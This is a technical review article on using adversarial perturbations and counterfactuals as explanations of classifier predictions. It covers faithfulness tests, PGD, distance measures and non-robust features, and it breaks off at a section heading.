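# Adversarial perturbations as explanations of neural network predictions, and the case for their faithfulness

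## Explanations, faithfulness and adversarial attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine learning model change its prediction. Security researchers study these perturbations because attackers could exploit them, for example by altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier misidentify the object. Researchers in explainable AI, which studies why models give particular outputs, use perturbations to look for the features behind a prediction. If the smallest change that overturns a prediction alters certain pixels, words or table columns, those features are good candidates for what the model relied on. Whether the model did rely on them is a question of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the basis of the model's prediction.

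In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rule these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Lenders now use complex machine learning models for these decisions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret the rule as requiring faithful explanations, since a lender could otherwise give a harmless reason for a denial that was actually based on a protected characteristic.

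### Classifiers and feature attribution

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or the entries on a loan form, and returns one class from a fixed set. A neural network computes a score for each class, usually converted to a probability, and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie and the model switches from one class to another.

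Feature attribution, the most common kind of explanation for a single prediction, gives every input feature an importance score. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that takes the model and the input and returns one number per feature. The simplest version is the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Yeh and colleagues derive it as the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of the importance scores that best predict the change in output when one feature moves by ε. A second version, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which turns a sensitivity into an estimate of how much the feature contributes to the output.

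The gradient and gradient times input can rank features differently even on a trivial model. Suppose a loan classifier computes the score 4a + 3b − 7, where a is income and b is years in the current job, both on some convenient scale, and approves applicants who score above zero. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 3 and gets the loan. The gradient is (4, 3), which ranks income first, while gradient times input is (4, 6), which ranks job tenure first. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in each feature, while the product divides among the features the 10-point difference between this applicant's score and that of an all-zero application. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately for this reason.

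In that model the slopes are the same everywhere. In a neural network they vary from point to point, so the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent or very different. The gradient answers that only where the model is close to linear over the whole distance, and ordinary training does nothing to make it so. (Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the slopes along a path between two inputs.)

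### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) illustrates this difference with a model that labels a photograph of a car on a road "car". If roads and cars appeared together in the training photographs and the model relied mostly on the road, then a heat map that highlights the road is faithful, although most people would think it was an error. A heat map that highlights the car looks right but is unfaithful. Many evaluations score heat maps by their overlap with a box that a person drew around the object, so they would reward the unfaithful map here.

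Making explanations more plausible does not reliably make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments on training methods that use explanations to guide what a model learns. Two of the methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. A third made models more robust to a misleading shortcut in the data but could also make their explanations less faithful.

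It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful, because there is no independent record of the model's reasons to compare it with. Engineers can inspect every weight and intermediate value in a network, but these are millions of numbers, and none is marked as a reason. Asking people to judge does not help either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not have needed one. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to grade against.

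An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its output.

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions vary across tasks and models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a very weak requirement from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), that an explanation method cannot be explaining the model if its output stays the same after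 the model's weights are randomised. Passing this check is little evidence that a method is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs.

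### Removal tests and their two weaknesses

The usual proxy is the removal test: delete or mask the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the prediction score moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven text datasets, proposed a pair of such tests that are now standard. Let s(x) be the probability of the predicted class and R the set of words that the explanation selects. Then

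comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Suppose a film review gets a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and the explanation picks out "superb" and "moving". Without those two words the probability falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those two words it is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good results. (The name of the second measure misleads: a lower sufficiency score is better.)

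Petsiuk and colleagues use a similar approach for images. Their deletion test gradually removes pixels, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Their insertion test adds pixels to an empty canvas in the same order, so a larger area is better. These tests can disagree; Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

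A more basic difficulty is that a network has no input for "nothing", so a removed pixel has to be replaced with some value, called the baseline. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that when the baseline is black, removing a bright pixel is a large change that tends to move the score a lot, removing a dark pixel is a small change, and removing a black pixel is no change at all. They prove that a feature whose value equals the baseline doesn't affect the deletion and insertion scores, however much the model relies on it. An explanation therefore gets no credit for correctly marking a black dog. Gradient times input has the same problem, because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which is zero for black.

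Other fillers cause the same problem in other parts of the image. Blurring, for example, barely changes areas that were already out of focus. Hsieh and colleagues also reran insertion and deletion with baselines of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Two well-known attribution methods that use a zero baseline did much better when the test's baseline was close to zero than when it was 0.75 or 1, so the test partly measured whether its baseline matched the method's. Hsieh and colleagues were promoting a competing method that uses no baseline, but the theorem about black pixels does not depend on that, because it follows in one line from the definitions.

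The other weakness is that masked inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained, where photographs do not have grey holes in them. Madsen and colleagues argue that a drop in score on such an input reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar material and may have little to do with the role of the missing feature. Petsiuk and colleagues found a similar problem when adding pixels to a plain canvas. If the pixels happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon with high probability. They therefore represented missing pixels differently in the two halves of their test, using a blurred canvas for insertion but keeping a constant colour for deletion. Blurring would not work for deletion because a good classifier fills in small blurred patches from the surroundings, so the score would hardly move.

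*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and stays near it at first, while insertion starts from a black image far from the real one. That reasoning seems sound, though the paper's own attribution method also does best on deletion. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs favour the more thorough remedy of hiding words at random during training, so that the model learns what a missing word looks like. They built their language model, Steerling-8B, this way. This is a sensible fix for new models, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model and cannot retrain it.

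### Adversarial examples and the smallest flipping change

Removal tests make large changes with an arbitrary filler. An adversarial attack makes a small change and picks it for its effect. Write δ for a list of changes, one per feature, and ‖δ‖ for its overall size. The attack tries to solve a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that is close to x and satisfies the constraint f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The smallest such δ is the minimal flipping change, and its size is the distance from x to the decision boundary. In a targeted attack, the constraint is instead f(x + δ) = t, and the goal is to find the smallest change that produces the chosen class t.

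Which change counts as smallest depends on how one measures size, and four distances are in common use. The loan applicant from earlier, who is 3 points above the threshold, illustrates how much they differ. The changes below bring the score exactly to the threshold of zero, and slightly larger ones would reverse the decision.

| Distance | What it measures | Smallest change for the applicant | Size |
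|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many features change | Income falls by 0.75, or tenure falls by 1 | 1 |
| L1 | The sum of the absolute changes | Income falls by 0.75 | 0.75 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | Income falls by 0.48 and tenure by 0.36 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | The largest change to any one feature | Both fall by 0.43 | 0.43 |

The smallest change under L1 alters only income, while the smallest under L-infinity alters both features equally. Under L0, changing either feature counts the same. The model and the applicant are the same in each case, so an explanation based on the smallest change depends on how distance is measured. In images, L0 attacks tend to alter a few pixels drastically, while L-infinity attacks tend to spread a faint change over the whole picture.

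Simple algebra gives the answers in the table because the boundary is a straight line. For a neural network an attacker has to search, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a standard way to do it. It works inside a fixed radius r around the original input:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within distance r of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that grows as the model's probability for the original class falls.
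3. Move the input one step in the direction that raises the loss. Under L2 the step follows the gradient itself; under L-infinity every feature moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. If the new point lies further than r from x, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside the radius. Bring any impossible values, such as a negative brightness, back into range.
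5. Check the predicted class. If it has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the budget of steps runs out.

The slopes in step 2 are closely related to those that gradient attribution uses as importance scores. But PGD recomputes them after every update to the input, so it can follow a curved boundary that a single gradient would miss.

One run of PGD shows only whether it found a perturbation within radius r that flips the prediction. To estimate the smallest such perturbation, Hsieh and colleagues use a binary search, reducing the radius after a success and increasing it after a failure. They run each attack for 100 steps. PGD needs gradients, so models such as decision trees require other attacks, some of which use only the predicted class.

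A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction. If an attack flips it with a change of size 0.5, the smallest such change is at most 0.5 and may well be smaller. A failed attack does not prove that no such change exists, since the gradient-based search may have missed it. Computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks. Hsieh and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

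A verifier is a program that proves whether any adversarial example exists within a stated region. A proof that none exists within 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.2, so if an attack has found one at 0.5, the true minimum lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Hsieh and colleagues considered verifiers but used only PGD, because in 2020 verifiers were very slow and their lower bounds on ordinarily trained networks were often loose. When an explanation relies only on an attack, "the smallest change" means the smallest change that the attack found, and the true minimum may involve different features.

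## Why the smallest change that flips a prediction might explain it

Explaining a decision by the smallest change that would reverse it is an idea with roots in law and philosophy as well as security research. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that a bank could give a rejected applicant without describing the inside of its model. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They call a statement like this a counterfactual explanation, meaning one that gives a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so the explanation describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the decision is reversed.

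### Counterfactuals and attacks solve the same problem

To find such a change, Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f returns a score instead of a class, y′ is the score the applicant wants, and d is a distance. The squared term penalises missing y′, and the distance term penalises moving away from the original input. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues repeat it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other solutions can serve as additional explanations.

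An adversarial attack minimises ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). This is the same as searching for a counterfactual x′ = x + δ, with a strict requirement in place of the penalty for missing the target. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues call its output "a counterfactual by a different name", and they recommend borrowing the attackers' optimisation techniques, which already work on very large networks.

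Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how closely the algorithms agree. They began with a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights, and used squared L2 as the distance. Write s for the target score and μ for 1/λ. Wachter's method then changes the input by

(s − f(x)) / (μ + ‖w‖²) · w

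while DeepFool changes it by

−f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

The Carlini–Wagner attack, another standard one, changes the input by c·w, where the attacker sets c. All three methods move the input along the gradient w and differ only in how far. If the target is the threshold itself (s = 0), the counterfactual approaches DeepFool's result as μ shrinks to zero, which happens when Wachter's search keeps raising λ. The Carlini–Wagner result also matches DeepFool's if c = −f(x)/‖w‖². Pawelczyk and colleagues give a non-zero μ at which they say the counterfactual matches exactly, but their derivation omits a factor of 1/μ. With that factor restored, the match is exact only in the limit as μ goes to zero.

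For example, if we drop the constant from the earlier loan model, the score is 4a + 3b and the threshold is 0. Here a and b measure income and job tenure relative to a reference applicant, so they can be negative. An applicant with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 10. DeepFool changes (a, b) by (−1.6, −1.2), which lands exactly on the boundary. Wachter's method with μ = 1 changes them by about (−1.54, −1.15) and stops slightly short, at a score of 0.38. With μ = 0.01, the remaining score is 0.004.

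For a linear model, the smallest L2 change that flips the prediction is a multiple of the gradient, so it ranks the features exactly as the gradient does. The smallest change can add information beyond the gradient only where the decision boundary curves or where the explainer uses a different distance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far apart the answers can be when μ is not zero. For DeepFool, the L2 distance between the two solutions is at most

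‖ (s − f(x))/μ · (I − wwᵀ/(μ + ‖w‖²)) + f(x)/‖w‖² · I ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, −cI replaces the last term inside the norm. Pawelczyk and colleagues infer from these formulas that counterfactuals and attacks are most alike for inputs near the boundary, where f(x) is close to s. They checked the bounds on real data and found no violations, but that is weak evidence because the bounds can be very loose. For the applicant above with μ = 1, the two solutions are 0.08 apart and the bound is 48. It also grows without limit as μ shrinks, which is exactly when the solutions converge.

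Their experiments used records of incomes, criminal defendants and German credit applicants. They ranked the features by how much each algorithm changed them, then computed the correlation between rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On small neural networks trained on the income and defendant data, the correlations between Wachter's method and the two attacks were 0.92 to 0.97. They also tested one counterfactual method and one attack that both search with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic records. Those two had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with each other, but only 0.63 to 0.74 with the gradient-based algorithms. (For this pair the proven bound is L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the search radii at which each succeeded and L limits how fast the generator's output can change.) So the search method, rather than whether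 an algorithm was designed to explain or to attack, predicted agreement.

Pawelczyk and colleagues' set-up favoured this result because they used L2 distance throughout and let every feature change. Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance and regard that choice as one of the main differences between their method and an adversarial attack.

### What separates an explanation from an attack

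Wachter and colleagues see two differences between adversarial perturbations and counterfactual explanations. Attackers mostly use distance measures that favour small changes to many features, whereas people need an explanation that changes only a few. Attacked images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. They accept that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can characterise that space better.

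Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. They cite work by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. No change could alter fewer features, yet it still looks like an attack and explains nothing. Attacked images can also exist in the actual world, and therefore in a possible one, since some still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

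Browne and Swift answer that the features in Wachter's examples mean something to the reader, while pixels don't. "Your income was too low" is informative even to someone who disputes the decision, but nobody learns from the redness of one pixel why a network labeled an image "building". Browne and Swift think the same computation could explain image classifiers if researchers found meaningful features inside the network. In their invented example, a network would have labeled an image "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They add that neurons with such a clear meaning seem to be the exception.

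Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that meaningful features cannot define the difference either. An applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she owns has attacked the model through a feature that everyone understands, and some researchers have produced sensible counterfactuals for images. Freiesleben proposes two other criteria:

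- The model must misclassify an adversarial example, whereas it may classify a counterfactual correctly. Imagine a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. The nearest input to a particular 3 that it labels 9 really is a 9, so it is a counterfactual, but it cannot fool anybody.
- A counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an attack only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

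These distinctions matter to different degrees for faithfulness. Misclassification depends on the true label, but a flip reveals the same thing about the model whether the new label is right or wrong. Browne and Swift's distinction concerns whether people can understand an explanation, not whether it is faithful.

Closeness matters because it can rule out irrelevant features. Freiesleben imagines two altered applications that would both succeed. One is the nearest possible, and the other is identical except that it also changes the applicant's gender. If the model ignores gender, both changes flip the decision, but the second wrongly presents gender as a cause. A smallest change under L0, L1 or L2 cannot include an irrelevant feature, because undoing that part would give a smaller change that still flips the prediction. A smallest change under L-infinity can include one, because L-infinity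 measures only the largest change to any single feature, so an irrelevant feature can move as far as the most altered one without making the overall change larger.

### The argument for faithfulness

The case for treating a minimal flipping change as a faithful explanation rests on four premises:

1. Anyone can run the model on x and on x + δ and see the class change, so "this change flips the prediction" is a true statement about the model.
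2. The method needs no surrogate, meaning a simpler model that imitates the original one around a given input.
3. The method needs no baseline, so nobody has to choose a value to stand for an absent feature.
4. A small change keeps the input near the original, and therefore near the kind of data on which the model was trained.

If all this holds, the features that changed are ones on which the prediction depended.

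Wachter and colleagues draw on the theory of knowledge to support this inference. If a person believes p, but would not believe it if q were false, then q explains the belief, whether or not q is a good reason for it. For example, someone may trust an acquaintance because she is a Capricorn, and this correctly explains the trust even if astrology is nonsense. The explanation describes the believer rather than the world, just as a faithful explanation of a prediction describes the model.

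It is very hard to dispute that the change flips the model's prediction. Surrogate methods offer no claim this secure, because a surrogate that matches the model near one input can be badly wrong at others. Wachter and colleagues show that surrogates can also give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when there is only one variable. But attackers who cannot see inside a model often use surrogates too. They build their examples on an imitation of the model and hope that the examples also fool the real one. Freiesleben doubts that explanations should come from such methods. One query to the real model would confirm the flip, but it would not show that the change was the smallest.

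Doing without a baseline solves the problem of the black dog, since an attack can alter a black pixel as easily as any other. But the method still requires an arbitrary choice, because someone has to decide how to measure the distance between inputs.

The premise about staying near the training data is the weakest of the four, at least for images. A slightly altered photograph is close to a real one but may not resemble one in the respects that affect the network's output. Freiesleben explains that this is likely because real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and training images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's label for it is not trustworthy. Removal tests face the same off-distribution objection, though they make much larger changes.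 The problem is smaller for tables with a few columns, because models extrapolate better there and the columns depend on one another in simpler ways.

Even if all four premises hold, one true counterfactual need not be a complete account of the model's reasons. Suppose that a lender approves anyone over 25 who earns more than £30,000. For a 60-year-old earning £31,000, the smallest change that reverses the approval is a slightly lower income. That is true, but the model also required her to be over 25, and the explanation leaves this out. (Whether the features in an explanation would be enough to guarantee the prediction is a separate matter, which needs different methods.)

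The gap matters most for discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam scores and race. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For the black students in their examples, these included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. For the white students, the changes left race alone, even though the same network had scored them, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A lender could therefore hide discrimination by giving a rejected applicant a true counterfactual about her income and not mentioning her race.

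There may also be several equally small changes, each altering different features, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. Wachter and colleagues favour presenting a varied set, but Freiesleben considers it unsettled how many to present and which ones.

A true statement about the model is not always good advice. Freiesleben describes a rejected applicant who learns that a higher salary would have got her the loan. By the time she earns it, she may be five years older, and the model may reject her for her age. That would not make the explanation unfaithful, since it described only the model's response to one altered application.

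### How distance and units change the explanation

The smallest change depends on the units of the features as well as on the distance. Take again the applicant who scores 10 under the model 4a + 3b, and suppose b is job tenure in years. If we rewrite the same model with tenure in decades, the weight on b becomes 30 and the applicant's value of b becomes 0.2, so the score is still 10.

| Method | Result (a, b) with b in years | Result (a, b) with b in decades |
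|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 change | (−2.5, 0) | (0, −0.33) |
| Smallest L2 change | (−1.6, −1.2) | (−0.04, −0.33) |
| Smallest L-infinity change | (−1.43, −1.43) | (−0.29, −0.29) |
| Gradient times input | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |

When tenure (b) is measured in years, the smallest L1 change alters only a, because removing 10 points takes a change of 10/4 = 2.5 in a but 10/3, or about 3.33, in b. The explanation omits tenure, even though tenure supplies 6 of the applicant's 10 points and ranks first by gradient times input. When tenure is measured in decades, the required change in b shrinks to a third of a unit, and the smallest L1 change alters only b. The applicant and the model's decisions are the same in both cases. The explanation thus depends on the distance measure and the units, so anyone who reports a minimal flipping change should report them too.

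Unlike the smallest change, gradient times input is unaffected by rescaling a feature, but it depends on the feature's zero point, which serves as its baseline. If the lender measured tenure from two years instead of from zero, this applicant's tenure would be 0 and so would its attribution, while every smallest change in the table would stay the same.

Wachter and colleagues cancel the units by dividing the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far people in the dataset typically are from its median. They add up the results, as in L1, so that few features change. But the explanation now depends on who else is in the dataset. In the example, the smallest change alters b whenever the deviation of b in years is more than 4/3 that of a. Two banks could run the same model on the same applicant and give different explanations because their other customers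 differ.

Their law school network shows the same effect on real data. One student had a predicted grade above the average, and the question was what would bring it down to the average:

| Distance | Previous grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| L2, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| L1, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

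Grade averages span only a few points, so an unscaled distance treats even a large drop in grades as a small change, and here the search produced a negative average, which no student can have. After scaling, nearly all of the change is in the exam score. A reader would conclude that the prediction depended mostly on grades if they saw only the unscaled answer, or that grades didn't matter if they saw only the last row.

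### When the smallest change looks like noise

A further objection is that the smallest change that flips an image classifier's prediction usually looks like faint static, and it is hard to believe that static explains why a network classified an image as a dog. The network may use patterns that people cannot see, in which case the static is a faithful but implausible explanation. Or the static may exploit a quirk in the network's behaviour that has nothing to do with how it recognises dogs.

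Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found strong evidence that networks do use such patterns. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero over the dataset. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y·g(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

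It is robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image:

average of [minimum over allowed δ of y·g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to a photograph can reverse what the feature indicates.

Their main experiment tests whether the patterns in adversarial perturbations are useful in this sense:

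1. Take each training image and choose a target class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns the same new class to every image of a given class.
2. Perturb the image very slightly, so that an ordinarily trained network puts it in the target class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person it now looks mislabelled, for example a dog with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
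5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

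Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks had seen only images that looked mislabelled, so whatever they learned about real cats must have come almost entirely from the perturbations. The fixed-rule result is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that with random targets, a little information about the visible object can leak into the new labels. Under the fixed rule, such leakage would lower accuracy, because a network that learned the visible shapes would call every test dog a cat.

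Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on fixed-rule data made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these data. This fits their explanation that attacks transfer between networks because different networks pick up the same non-robust features from the data.

They conclude that as long as models rely on such features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful. If so, a faithful explanation of these models should sometimes look like static. Methods that force the change to look natural would then make the explanation more plausible by hiding part of what the model uses.

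That conclusion is a little too strong, because people are not completely blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the debate, cites an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are. They found that these features help in ordinary supervised training, where a network learns from labelled images, but are of little use in methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They therefore consider these features shortcuts specific to supervised training. This may well be right, but it doesn't count against using adversarial perturbations as explanations, because a faithful explanation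 should show whatever the classifier relies on, including shortcuts.

In a more damaging reply to the 2019 experiment, Preetum Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". According to Ilyas and colleagues, he built perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and found that a new network cannot learn to classify well from them. Ilyas and colleagues claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and accept that there can be others.

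A perturbation of Nakkiran's kind satisfies the first premise of the argument for faithfulness, since it flips this network's prediction. But its pattern is no use for learning the classes in ordinary photographs, so the network can hardly have relied on it to recognise the dog. A flip by itself proves only that the network is sensitive to a pattern, not that it relies on it. The relabelling experiment establishes reliance for perturbations on average, but not for the particular one offered as an explanation.

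Researchers are still proposing causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes them to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. If overlap is the cause, a perturbation could activate the network's internal signal for "cat" by interference, without containing anything the network normally treats as evidence of a cat.

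*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that helps tell the cases apart. It used adversarial images built, like Nakkiran's, so as not to transfer. The experimenters altered these images with the same random changes that had been used to add variety to the network's training data, and in about 86% of cases the network went back to the correct label. The paper concludes that much of these images' success does not come from manipulating features of the data, though it adds that bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum. Someone who wants to use a flipping change as an explanation could run the same check with little computation. If the flip disappears under such alterations, they have good reason to suspect a quirk. If it survives, the result is less conclusive, because about one in seven of these non-transferring examples survived as well.

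## Explaining an input by one prediction-flipping change

The simplest way to use an attack as an explanation is to run it once and report the change it finds. This works best on tabular data, where readers can understand a change to a column such as age or working hours. On images, the change usually looks like static, so researchers have added steps and constraints to make it easier to interpret. The more they add, the harder it is to tell how much of the explanation comes from the classifier.

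### Training a network to output the change

An attack has to search afresh for every input, which is slow. Chapman-Rounds, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, instead trained a neural network to output the minimal flipping change directly. Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, in *FIMAP*, published a revised version in 2021. Both versions need only the original model's predictions on a dataset, so they also work for models without gradients, such as random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. For a model f with two classes, training has two stages:

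1. Train a network s to imitate f. This surrogate supplies the gradients that the next stage needs.
2. Freeze s and train a second network g, which takes an input x and outputs a change g(x).

The second stage minimises this loss, summed over the dataset:

−log s_other(x + g(x)) + λ‖g(x)‖

s_other is the probability that the surrogate gives to the class f did not predict. The first term rewards a flip, the second penalises large changes under L2, and λ sets the balance between them. (The formula printed in both papers includes the first term for only one of the two classes. Taken literally, it would leave inputs of the other class unchanged, but the text describes training on flipped labels for every input.) A category such as occupation cannot change by a small amount, so for those columns g outputs a probability for each possible value and samples one. A fixed penalty, η, applies to each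 category that changes.

After training, one pass through g gives an explanation, and reversing the explanation's signs gives a feature attribution. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues compared these attributions with those from LIME, a popular method that samples points around an input, fits a linear model to f's predictions on them, and uses that model's weights as the attribution. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, with a random forest as the model, the average cosine similarity between g's attributions and LIME's was 0.936 over 2,000 points. Leaving out the 10% of points with the smallest changes raised the average to 0.964.

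We would expect this agreement wherever the decision boundary is nearly straight. It is weak evidence of faithfulness because LIME is itself a surrogate method. The papers extend the claim to SHAP, a related family of methods that divide a prediction among the features, but they report similarity figures only for LIME.

LIME took 214 seconds to explain the 2,000 points. FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then 0.013 seconds to produce all its explanations, so it was four times faster on this batch with training included and about 16,000 times faster without it. Both papers claim a speedup of five orders of magnitude, which is more than these timings support, but FIMAP still has a real advantage for anyone who has to explain predictions continuously.

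The size of the change also gives a rough measure of confidence, because a small change means that the input is near the boundary. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues tested this on data that a straight line separates into two classes, except for one patch where the classes mix. Inside the patch, LIME's explanations for one class looked like those elsewhere on that class's side of the line, so a user had no reason to suspect a problem. EMAP's directions there were partly wrong, and its average similarity to LIME fell to 0.688, but its tiny changes were a warning. There would be no such warning for an input that the model gets confidently wrong, far from any boundary.

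The argument for faithfulness applies only partly to FIMAP, because g learns to flip the prediction of a surrogate, which may not flip the model's. On the crescents, and on handwritten 3s and 8s, the surrogate agreed with the random forest on about 98% of test inputs. On census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, it agreed on only 88%, and the changes succeeded for 85% of people. The papers do not state whether success meant flipping the surrogate's prediction or the forest's.

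The census examples show a more serious problem:

| Original record | Altered record | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|
| Black man, 36, craft or repair work, 9 years of education, 40 hours a week | White, age 40.5, 42.7 hours | Rises above $50,000 |
| White woman, 32, sales, 9 years of education, 40 hours a week | Male, age 39.8, 5 years of education, 42 hours | Rises above $50,000 |
| White man, 31, executive or managerial work, 11 years of education, 40 hours a week | Sales, age 39.7, 5.3 years of education, 41.8 hours | Falls below $50,000 |

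An auditor would want to find the changes of race and sex. But age and working hours go up in all three records, even though two of the predictions rise and one falls. The second person also gets a higher prediction with four fewer years of education. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suspect that correlations in the model's decision boundary caused the education changes. Because g has to work for every input, it may also have learned some adjustments that it applies to almost everyone. If so, those adjustments are not needed to flip the prediction, and the change is not minimal. Restoring one column at a time and rerunning the model would show which changes matter.

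The answer also depends partly on λ and η, because the data don't determine how many years of age are equivalent to a change of race. The experiments used λ = 0.1 and η = 2.0, because with a lower η the method changed too many categories for the result to be informative.

Using a second network makes the explanations more consistent between training runs. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues first used the surrogate's gradient as the explanation and found that it changed when they retrained the surrogate, especially near the boundary. With g added, two separate training runs on the handwritten digits gave input changes with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

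### Turning an attack into image regions

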